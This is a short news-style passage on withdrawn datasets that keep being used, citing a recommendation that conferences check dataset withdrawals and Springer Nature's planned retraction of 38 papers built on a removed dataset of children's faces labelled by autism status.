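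Creators who withdraw a dataset cannot stop its use on their own. Peng and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to name the datasets they use and check whether the creators have withdrawn them. Publishers can also retract papers, and The Transmitter reports that Springer Nature plans to retract 38 publications that used a dataset of children's faces labelled as autistic or not. The website Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking the site's terms. The man who had posted it later put the files on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users had posted apparent copies. Those copies disappeared from Kaggle only after a journalist asked about them.
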